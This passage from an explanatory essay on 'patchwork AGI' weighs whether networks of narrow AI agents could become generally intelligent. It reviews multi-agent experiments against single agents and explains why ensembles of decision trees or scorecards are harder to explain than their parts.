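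Patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at assigning tasks and choosing tools. Few agents would work together while connecting them was expensive, but the network could grow quickly if common standards brought the cost close to zero. Tomašev and colleagues think that general capability might emerge without a central orchestrator, and that people might not recognise it at first. The network could also include people, hired by the agents for specialised or physical jobs. It would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

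### The financial report, agent by agent

Tomašev and colleagues say that four agents can together produce the financial report described earlier, which none of them can produce alone. The narrower each agent could be, the more this example supports the argument about narrow systems.

| Agent | Job | What a narrow system could do | What needs broader understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assigns the parts and writes the report | Fill in a fixed template | Decide what to investigate and what the results mean |
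| B | Finds market news and company filings | Fetch a filing by company name and year | Judge which news matters to the company |
| C | Extracts figures such as revenue and net income | Nearly all of it, if filings have a standard layout | Notice that a company has changed how it counts revenue |
| D | Runs code to analyse trends | Calculate growth rates | Choose an analysis that suits the figures and the market |

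Agent C is the closest to a narrow system. Agents B and D could be narrow if somebody decided in advance which sources to search and which calculations to run. Agent A could be narrow only if every report had the same form. In that case, the four narrow systems could produce financial reports, but they could not investigate a suspected fraud, even though much of the work would be similar.

It is also unclear what the group adds. If all four agents contain the same language model, they may differ only in their tools and instructions. Agent A might have been able to write the whole report alone if it had been given a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code. The group would then have supplied access that A lacked, rather than an intellectual ability. The example would support the first claim better if C could understand filings that A could not.

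### What the claim requires

Four agents can divide up one financial report because the parts of such a report are well known. For a combined system to be generally intelligent, the same approach would have to work for almost any task that people can do. That requires:

1. coverage, so that some component can do each part of the task;
2. decomposition, or splitting the task into parts that suit the components;
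3. routing, which means sending each part to a component that can do it;
4. compatible interfaces, so that each component gets what it needs in a form it can use (the lender's systems in the first section failed here);
5. reassembly, or turning the results into an answer to the original request, even when they conflict;
6. a way to gain skills that no component has.

Developers can cover more tasks by building more systems. Vector lookup helps send each task to a suitable system, and common protocols help the systems exchange information. Breaking a task into parts, combining the results and gaining new skills are harder because they depend on understanding the task.

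A system could not avoid that need by trying every combination. With 1,000 services, there are a billion possible sequences of three steps and 10³⁰ of ten. Even with a perfect test for the right result, the system would have to rule out nearly all the sequences without trying them.

### Is the coordinator the real general intelligence?

If one system has to understand every new task well enough to organise the work, that system may itself be generally intelligent, and the narrow systems only its tools. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, makes a version of this objection in *Comments on CAIS*. He argues that combining bounded modules to do new tasks well would require a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator of many services would also need to be very good at planning, and might have to follow complicated plans for a very long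 time, unlike a service that finishes one bounded job and stops.

Ngo guesses Drexler would reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. One might split tasks, another choose services, another check results and another assemble them, while an ordinary program with no intelligence runs each in turn. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, for example, an ordinary program coordinated more than a million steps, but the researchers had specified how to divide the puzzle.

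The service that splits tasks would be the hardest to keep narrow. A developer could build separate splitters for financial reports, legal disputes and building projects, each needing knowledge of only one field. But a task that suited none of them would need a new splitter, and something would have to work out how to make it. Dividing the coordinator therefore answers the objection only for familiar kinds of task. Unfamiliar ones still raise the difficulty Dai had already found in the service that creates new services.

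Another reply is that a market could replace the coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues credit Hadfield and Koh (2025) with outlining this arrangement for AI agents. An agent that sold financial reports might buy its figures from another agent, and each would need to know only its own part of the business. Human economies already work like this. Probably no one alive could make a laptop from ore and crude oil, yet companies make millions of them.

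But every buyer and seller in a human economy has general intelligence. A shopkeeper can notice a demand that nobody trained her to notice and start selling something new. Drexler's chemical company and another of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, a research institute that solves problems too broad for any one scholar, show that a group can do more than its members can alone, but those members are also people. No one yet knows whether a market of narrow programs could take up new kinds of work.

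A brain may be a better precedent, since no single region is generally intelligent. Ngo mentions the brain's lobes to make a different point, that "service" is too loose a term if it covers any useful computation. Unlike the systems in the first claim, the regions of a brain develop together, and nobody designs their jobs or the signals between them. The brain is therefore good evidence that limited parts can form a general whole, but much weaker evidence that separately built narrow systems can.

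The objection doesn't make the specialists unnecessary, though. A film producer may understand every job on a set without being able to act, light a scene or compose the music. Similarly, a coordinator with broad understanding might lack many skills that its components have, and the combined system would be more general than the coordinator alone. The sudden route to patchwork AGI is consistent with this, because a better orchestrator could make a network general overnight only if the network already had the skills. But this supports a weaker version of the first claim, in which one component is broad and the others may be narrow.

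### Would a single system do better?

Even if a combination of narrow systems were capable of general intelligence, a single system might outperform it. Developers would then have little reason to build the combination, at least once they could afford the single system. Ngo thinks the single system is likely to perform better. He argues in *Comments on CAIS* that the less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

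One of his reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Drexler holds that knowledge and information naturally form clusters, with little passing between them. Both may be right about different tasks. Agent C in the financial example might need to pass on only a dozen figures, but a service that understood Drexler's ideas would have to pass on its whole impression of them, and again each time a new paragraph changed it.

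Ngo accepts that a general system might have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others. He expects arrangements that emerge in training to perform better, because he thinks people aren't clever enough to know the best arrangement. If he is right, the most capable combinations will also be among the hardest to understand, which is relevant to the claim that combining systems widens the explainability gap.

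He also points out that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. Translating a contract, summarising it and finding a mistake in it all require understanding the contract. Three separate systems would each have to acquire that ability, so building one system that had it would probably be more efficient. The success of language models since then supports his argument.

Shah reaches a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In computer vision and language processing, he writes, systems trained end to end have done better than structured ones. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final output, instead of building and testing each part separately. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, argues more broadly that, over time, general methods that use growing computing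 power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Dividing a task into services by hand relies on such knowledge. Shah still expected combinations of services to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power.

Drexler replied to Shah by email that it is a mistake to think a single agent would by nature be more flexible, integrated or efficient than comparable services. In his view, a single agent only looks simpler because its mechanism is hidden inside a box. That is a fair answer to people who prefer a single agent for its simplicity, but it doesn't address Shah's evidence, which concerns performance. A system can be very complicated inside and still work better than one that engineers assembled from parts they understood.

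Systems may also fall between the two extremes. Another commenter under Shah's summary described a language service that supplied text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Each of the three would keep its own job but send information about its errors back to the language service, which would adjust to suit them all. Shah largely agreed that systems could lie anywhere in this range. The main drawback he saw was that the services' shared representation would become harder for people to interpret.

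Further training might remove the divisions. On one view, the agents inside a larger system could merge under strong enough pressure to perform, perhaps with the one whose goals were most stable taking over. A counterargument is that goals may merge more easily than skills. A system that reasons about both engineering and social life may do better to keep the two kinds of reasoning specialised, because routing every memory and consideration through one point would create a bottleneck. Both arguments are speculative. Even if the counterargument is right, the result would be one agent with specialised parts, and it would be unclear whether to call it a combined system.

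Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* casts doubt on whether people will keep coordinating narrow systems. A tool AI, in Branwen's terms, only provides information or predictions, and people decide what to do with them. Branwen argues that agents that act on their own and learn how to learn will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money. Companies would then have a reason to replace the person who passes a script from one program to the next with an agent that does the same job faster. The argument is a weaker objection to patchwork AGI, whose components are already agents.

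### How general is a patchwork?

A combined system with many skills can have serious gaps, and an average score may hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems from 0 to 100 in ten broad mental abilities and averaging the results. Under that rule, an excellent score in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence should instead require adequate ability in every essential area.

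The measure uses a family of averages. For scores s₁ to s_n and a number p,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s_nᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

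Suppose that three systems each have three skills.

| Skill scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 | about 19 |
| 67, 67, 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 100, 100, 30 | 77 | 67 | 56 | about 67 |

The first two systems have the same arithmetic mean, but the one with a missing skill gets a far lower final score. (Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a point so that the formula still works, which makes the first system's geometric mean about 0.2 instead of 0.) Raising the missing skill from 0 to 30 adds ten points to the arithmetic mean but nearly fifty to the final score. A developer aiming for a high score should therefore add a component for the missing skill, even a mediocre one, before improving the system's existing skills.

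Fourati applied the measure to published scores for two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-4, from 2023, had an arithmetic mean of 27 but a final score of 7, and GPT-5, from 2025, had a mean of 58 but a final score of 24. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. When Fourati raised only that score to 30 for a hypothetical successor, the final score rose substantially.

Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on one such test, ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. But the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence. The measure also depends heavily on which abilities count as essential. One of the ten is processing sound. A person born deaf might score zero on it and so get a very low final score, though nobody would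 conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence.

The measure captures a patchwork's coverage of skills well. If three specialists each score 100 in a different skill and 0 in the other two, each has an arithmetic mean of 33 and a geometric mean of 0. If a router always chose the right specialist, the combined system would score 100 in every skill and 100 overall. But that score would come from testing the skills one at a time, and the system might still fail to describe an X-ray in Spanish, because that requires two specialists to work together and something to recognise that both are needed.

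Tomašev and colleagues propose a criterion that comes closer to testing this. A network would count as patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental abilities. To apply the criterion, researchers would give the network tasks that need several skills at once and compare its results with those of its best member working alone with the same tools.

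## What have experiments found when AI systems are combined?

Researchers have often compared groups of agents with single agents, which is the comparison Tomašev and colleagues' criterion requires. Groups do much better on some tasks and much worse on others, and part of their advantage comes from using more computing power. Nearly all the agents in these experiments contain general language models, so the components are already broad.

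### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, such as analysing companies' finances and fixing bugs in software. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the study of correlated errors.) They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and structure.

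- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other directly.

An independent team in this sense has no step that picks the majority answer, so its poor results aren't evidence against voting ensembles. The table gives the average task completion rates for three of the five arrangements.

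| Task set | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | about 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | about 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | about 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft, a video game | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Debating teams scored slightly higher than a single agent on web search (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all task sets and team structures, using a team lowered the score by 0.3% on average, but the effects ranged from a 70% drop to an 81% gain.

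The successful finance experiment resembles the financial report example that Tomašev and colleagues imagined. A single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, then other information, but its research was never broad enough. The centralised team assigned the news to one agent, the filings to another and the company's operations to a third, and the coordinator combined their findings. Each agent could work without waiting for the others.

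In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on a grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed doing, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task. Kim and colleagues gave the finance and Minecraft tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone can't explain why performance improved on one and fell sharply on the other. Whether the parts of a task depend on each other seems to matter more.

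They also fitted a statistical model that predicts which structure will suit a task. It picked the best of the five in 87% of the cases they had held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. Predicting actual scores was much harder for a kind of task missing from the data. A general combined system would constantly face that problem, because it would have to choose how to organise itself for new kinds of task.

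The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from logs of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The ordinary measure of amplification divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and it was only about 1.1 to 1.3. A single agent already failed about half of the tasks, so a team could fail at most about twice as many. A coordinator that checks results seems to help, but once the researchers took account of other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

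### Is it the team or the extra computing power?

If five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, they make ten calls to a language model. If the team beats a single agent that made one call, the reason may be the discussion or just the larger number of attempts. As the jury theorem shows, a vote among several attempts can raise accuracy without any discussion.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects using results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Over 14 pairings of a language model with a test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 percentage points. But a majority vote of the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy by about three points.

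The debate also cost far more than the vote. Computing costs depend largely on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest answers. The number of separate attempts that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r,

where r is an answer's share of the combined length of the question and the answer. The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the reading. If the question and the answer are equally long, r is ½, and five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 10 + 10 = 20 separate attempts. The fair rival to such a debate would be a vote of 20, and Choi and colleagues' debaters lost to a vote of five.

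Exact matching is rarely possible, because systems also differ in cost, time, hidden reasoning and tool use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for such cases. If a team loses to a single agent that used no more resources than the team, a lack of resources can't explain the loss. If the team wins, its advantage is credible only if the agent used at least as many resources as the team.

The rule helps in interpreting the results of Kim and colleagues, who give two conflicting accounts of the budgets. They report that every system had the same budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt on average. But they also report that teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, and they describe these figures as multiples of its token budget. The teams' losses in Minecraft stand on either account, because the teams had at least as large a budget as the single agent. The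 gain in finance is less certain, because some of it might disappear if the single agent could work for as long as the centralised team, which was nearly four times as long by the second account.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 comparisons from nine studies in which a team of agents had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team showed no advantage over repeated attempts by a single agent. In the eight studies that allowed a comparison with repeated attempts or a matched budget, the teams did worse on average, by about four percentage points overall. This is a small collection, though, and several of the studies test debates in which every agent sees the same question, so the agents have little to tell each other.

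Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a much larger gain. A lead agent plans the research, gives parts of it to subagents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

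Anthropic did not give the single agent and the team equal amounts of computation. In its data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

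Each subagent has its own limit on how much text it can take in, so a team can use tokens to read more than one agent could hold in view. The test shows that the team was useful, but it can't show how much of the gain a single agent with four times the tokens could have matched.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and whole teams the same total limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model produces while reasoning before it answers. The questions required connecting several facts, such as which river flows through the birthplace of an opera's composer. One kind of team passed the question through a series of steps, another worked on separate parts at once, and a third gave its members roles such as solver and sceptic. In a fourth, two agents debated, and in a fifth, the agents answered independently and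 a judge chose among their answers.

With 100 thinking tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, the single agent averaged 29% and the debaters 37%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39%, the debaters 38% and the step-by-step team just under 38%. Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was either best or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every budget above the smallest.

The same token limit may not restrict single models and teams equally. When Google's Gemini models worked alone, the thinking they displayed stopped growing well below the limit. In teams, they displayed more under the same limit because each call produced its own thinking. This might explain an exception in the results, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in a debate on one set of questions with a 500-token limit.

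### Do better models make teams unnecessary?

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tended to stop helping, and then to make results worse, once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. For example, single agents fixed 52% of the software bugs, and every kind of team fixed fewer. A company that builds a team around today's models may therefore find that next year's model does as well alone.

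*PACE* contains a simple model of debate that suggests why. In each round, let a be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and b the chance that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. If a fraction p of the agents start out right, the expected change after one round is

(1 − p)a − pb.

This is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so that debate is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. If half the agents start out right, a round of debate adds 10 percentage points. If 80% start out right, it takes away 2, because there are few mistakes left to correct and many right answers to spoil. The turning point is 75%. (The model assumes that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many others disagree with it, which is unlikely to be true of real debates.)

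The 45% figure is uncertain because Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing one estimated effect by another, and one of the two was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They call the levelling-off their most robust finding, but after their checks, the evidence that extra agents help less on tasks a single agent already does well was only suggestive. The result that survived all the checks was that systems do better on those tasks. In finance, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the supposed limit, yet reached 79% in centralised teams.

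Finance may be an exception because the team covered more ground there as well as correcting mistakes. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still has to read the filings. Scores in the experiment also rose with the ability of the underlying model, whether it worked alone or in a team. So better models may remove the need for debate on many questions without removing the advantage of dividing up a large search. But Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than giving the older model twice as many tokens did.

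Larger teams have their own costs. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number of turns that a team of n agents takes as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent took about 7. The researchers concluded that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. The best size varied, however. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, improved up to seven agents and then got worse. In a test of building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the result.

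A patchwork AGI would presumably need far more than ten agents, but they would not all have to work on the same task. The experiments suggest that such a network would perform best if it used a few suitable agents for each task. That makes routing, the process of selecting those agents, more important.

### What a team can know that one agent can't

Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write after reading C. Then

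I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I(Y; M) measures how much the messages reveal about the answer. Messages written from C can't reveal more about the answer than C does. Any team strategy that works from the messages is also open to the single agent, which could write the same messages to itself and carry on from there. So the best possible single agent does at least as well as the best possible team.

Real agents fall short of the best possible performance, which gives a team one way to outperform a single agent. For example, a model that has to read a hundred long documents may overlook the one relevant line, which ten agents with ten documents each may find. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team could outperform a single agent that makes poor use of the information it is given.

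The other exception is more important for narrow systems. The inequality assumes that the team's messages come only from what the single agent can see. If each member has information that the others lack, the team may be able to answer a question that no member could answer alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme case, equivalent to three agents that each see one coin toss and must determine whether the total number of heads is odd. Any two agents that pool their results can still only guess, while all three together can work out the answer. Specialized training could have a similar effect, since a system trained to read X-rays has information that a translation system lacks, even if both receive the same file.

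Even when a team has the information it needs, its agents have to recognise what is worth passing on, pass it on and use it properly. *PACE* reports an experiment on a task called Hidden Profile, which splits the evidence among the agents so that they need to share it. A debating team scored lower than a control version in which the content of the messages was mismatched, and lower than random guessing among the four options. In human versions of this task, the facts that everyone shares usually favour a wrong option, which could explain a score below chance. The experiment used only one language model, so others may do better.

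### Mixing specialists

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that combining answers from different models works better than asking one model several times, as one might expect if the models have different strengths. Several models answer a question, and another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a final one.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, ran a stricter comparison. One version combined one answer from each of six models, and the other combined six answers from the best of those models. Both used the same aggregator. The test, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to judge whether a system's response to an instruction is better than a reference response. The best model alone won 53.1% of the time, the mixture won 59.1%, and the best model repeated six times won 65.7%. Both versions gained from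 having several answers, but the mixture included answers from five weaker models, which had won 25% to 44% of the time on their own.

More variety helped when the quality of the answers stayed the same. In more than 70 mixtures, Li and colleagues found that both quality and variety improved the final answers, but quality had the larger effect on all three tests, and about three times the effect on the coding test. In a separate trial, after the aggregator had processed 30 answers from one model, adding answers from an equally good second model raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding answers from a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5%.

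Their experiment with specialised models is closer to the argument about narrow systems. It used a general language model, one trained for computer code and one for mathematics. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| System | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, one answer | 66.2 | 36.3 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| Code model, one answer | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
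| Mathematics model, one answer | 54.4 | 27.9 | 69.6 | 50.6 |
| Best mixture, six answers | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Best model for each test, six answers | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 62.7 |

The best mixture, three answers from the code model and three from the mathematics model, beat six answers from the code model alone by only 0.35 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that sampling one model repeatedly remains competitive with mixing several.

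The last row supports a different conclusion, that specialists were most useful here when their answers weren't mixed with those of other specialists. The paper counts this row as repetition because only one model proposes answers to each question. But across the three tests it is also a division of labour, in which someone sends each question to the right specialist. This beats every mixture. Even a single answer from the right specialist would give an average of 61.7%, which is higher than the best mixture of six answers.

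The researchers routed the questions themselves, because they knew which test each one came from. A program could probably learn to tell a mathematics problem from code, but it would have a harder time routing a request that needed both, such as finding the mathematical mistake in flood-forecasting code. None of the three tests required the specialists to work together on a problem like that.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue on theoretical grounds that routing should have a far greater advantage. They suppose that the world contains K kinds of task, each of which depends on only a few underlying variables, at most d. A single model that must learn all of them at once faces a much larger number of variables, D. The examples needed for a given accuracy grow exponentially with the number of variables, so specialists can learn from far less data. With N examples in total,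 and leaving out constants, the error of the routed specialists divided by the error of the single model is about

K × N^(1/D − 1/d).

With 10 kinds of task, d = 5 and D = 20, the ratio is about 0.45 for a billion examples, so the specialists make less than half as many errors as the single model. For a million examples, the ratio is about 1.26 and the single model does better, because the specialists have to divide the data among them. The specialists' advantage grows with N, which is the basis for the claim that they will do better.

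But the derivation is a good argument for specialists only if someone has already divided up the problem correctly. It assumes that the tasks divide cleanly, that the router makes few or no mistakes, and that each specialist already uses only the variables that matter to its task. The single model isn't given any of this structure, although a large neural network may discover much of it during training. The calculation also leaves out what the tasks have in common, which was Ngo's reason for expecting one system to be more efficient.

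### How narrow were the components?

Even the specialised models were fairly broad. The mathematics model answered 54% of the general knowledge questions correctly, about twice the score expected from guessing among four options. In the other experiments, every agent could have attempted the whole task alone, so the researchers could compare one agent with a team. The million-step puzzle experiment also used a general model, restricted to one move at a time.

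None of these experiments shows general ability arising from narrow parts. The finance and web research results show that a group of general agents can complete tasks that one agent alone usually fails. Boosting uses narrow components, but only for a single task. A direct test would need components that are useless outside their own specialities, and tasks that require several of those specialities in a combination nobody had planned.

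Someone running that test would also have to decide how capable the coordinator could be. Anthropic found that its lead agent had to give each subagent an objective, a format for its results, advice on sources and clear limits to its task, not just a topic. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

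One result suggests that the coordinator need not be the most capable member of the team. In a small trial on web search, Kim and colleagues built centralised teams from strong and weak models by the same company. For all three companies tested, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. Mixed teams from the other two companies did worse than their all-strong teams. This counts somewhat against the objection that the coordinator must supply most of the intelligence. But the weak coordinators, GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are all general language models that can read an unfamiliar request and plan how to handle it.

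## Why might a combination be harder to explain than its parts?

When a group of AI systems does something that none of its members could do alone, explaining any one member leaves part of the result unexplained. Forests of decision trees are the clearest case, because each tree is narrow and easy to read, and mathematicians have worked out how much harder a forest is to explain than a single tree.

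### One tree and five hundred

Suppose that a bank screens card payments with three questions.

1. Is the payment above £500? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Did it come from abroad? If so, flag it. If not, allow it.
3. Is it the card's fifth payment within an hour? If so, flag it. If not, allow it.

This tree flags an £800 payment from abroad because the payment was above £500 and came from abroad. Given those two facts, nothing else about the payment could have changed the result.

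Now suppose the bank uses a forest of 500 trees, and 290 of them vote to flag the payment. Each has its own short reason. One depends on the amount and the country, another on the time of day and the type of shop. A list of all 290 reasons would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the customer what mattered, because the forest would still have flagged the payment if any 39 of those trees had voted the other way. To find out what mattered, someone has to work out which facts would keep at least 251 trees voting to flag, however the other facts varied.

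Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, measured this difference by the time a computer needs to explain a model's decisions. They call a model interpretable if that time doesn't explode as the model grows. They studied five kinds of explanation, each of a single decision. In the table, "hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

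| Explanation | What it tells the bank about a flagged payment | One tree | A forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason, checked | Whether certain facts guarantee the flag, whatever the other facts are | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | The fewest facts that guarantee the flag | Hard | Harder still |
| Smallest change | The fewest facts that would have to differ for the bank to allow the payment | Fast | Hard |
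| Count of completions | What share of all possible payments with certain facts the model would flag | Fast | Hard |
| Shapley values | How much each fact contributed, averaged over combinations of facts | Fast | Hard |

A computer can usually check quickly whether two facts guarantee a flag in a single tree. It goes through the endpoints one by one, looking for one that is consistent with both facts and is labeled "allow". In a forest, it may have to consider every combination of endpoints, one from each tree. If each tree has 20 endpoints, three trees have 8,000 combinations and ten trees have about 10 trillion.

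Bassan and colleagues show that four of the five explanations become efficient to compute again if the number of trees stays small and fixed. The exception is the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard to compute even for one tree. Making the trees smaller doesn't help in the same way, because a forest of many tiny trees is still hard to explain. The difficulty therefore comes from combining the trees' votes rather than from the complexity of the individual trees.

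The type of component matters too. A linear model works like a scorecard, adding up points for each fact and comparing the total with a threshold. Two linear models together can be hard to explain, even though people often consider each one easy to interpret. Suppose the bank flags a payment only if two scorecards agree. Both assign the same points, but one requires at least 100 and the other at most 100, so together they require exactly 100. Checking whether any selection from a long list of numbers adds up to an exact total is a classic hard problem called subset sum, which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

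For neural networks, they found no such gap between one model and several. An engineer can rewrite a voting group of networks as one larger network without much extra work, so explaining the group is in the same class of difficulty as explaining one network, which is already hard. These results are strong evidence about narrow components such as trees and scorecards, but they give no reason to think that explaining a vote among language models is in a harder class than explaining a single language model.

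The results also describe the worst case. If the usual beliefs about hard problems are right, no fast method works for every forest and every payment, but the payments a bank actually sees may be easier. Researchers already translate questions about forests into logical formulas and use general-purpose solvers, which often work well on problems that are hard in theory. An approximate explanation may also be quick to compute when an exact one is not.

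This standard measures a computer's effort, which is different from a person's, so even the tree with fifty thousand questions mentioned earlier counts as interpretable. Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, because a computer can explain the deep ones with less work. A customer who wanted to follow the reasoning might prefer many shallow ones.

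### Interactions multiply

The trouble with forests is one case of a general problem. A system of n components has n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets. A hundred components have 4,950 pairs, 110 times as many, and about 10³⁰ subsets. A computer that examined a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all.

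If any component can affect any other, explaining the combination requires accounting for pairs of components as well as each one alone. If a component's effect also depends on which others are present, the explanation must cover larger groups too. For example, a fault might appear only while three particular agents are running.

Shapley values, the last row of the table, show how subsets enter into an explanation. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the value that a subset S of the components achieves without the rest. Component i then receives

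φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S, and the first is a weight that makes the whole sum an average over every order in which the components could have joined.

Zhu and colleagues object that this method fails when the components form a chain, as the lender's document reader, scorer and letter writer from the first section do. Only all three together achieve anything, so v is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other subset. The document reader therefore adds value only when it joins the other two systems, and the weight for that case is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third. The same calculation applies to the scorer and the letter writer, so each system gets a third of the credit, whichever one is at fault.

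An engineer can avoid this by replacing components instead of removing them. With a substitute reader or scorer in place, every combination produces a letter, and the engineer can compare the letters. But the comparison may still not show which component is at fault.

### Information that no component holds

The exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they land the same.

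| Coin A | Coin B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 |

This is a two-coin version of the earlier puzzle about three agents that each see one coin toss. Either coin alone is useless for guessing the output, but both together settle it. If Y is the output, then

I(A; Y) = 0, I(B; Y) = 0, but I(A, B; Y) = 1 bit,

where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

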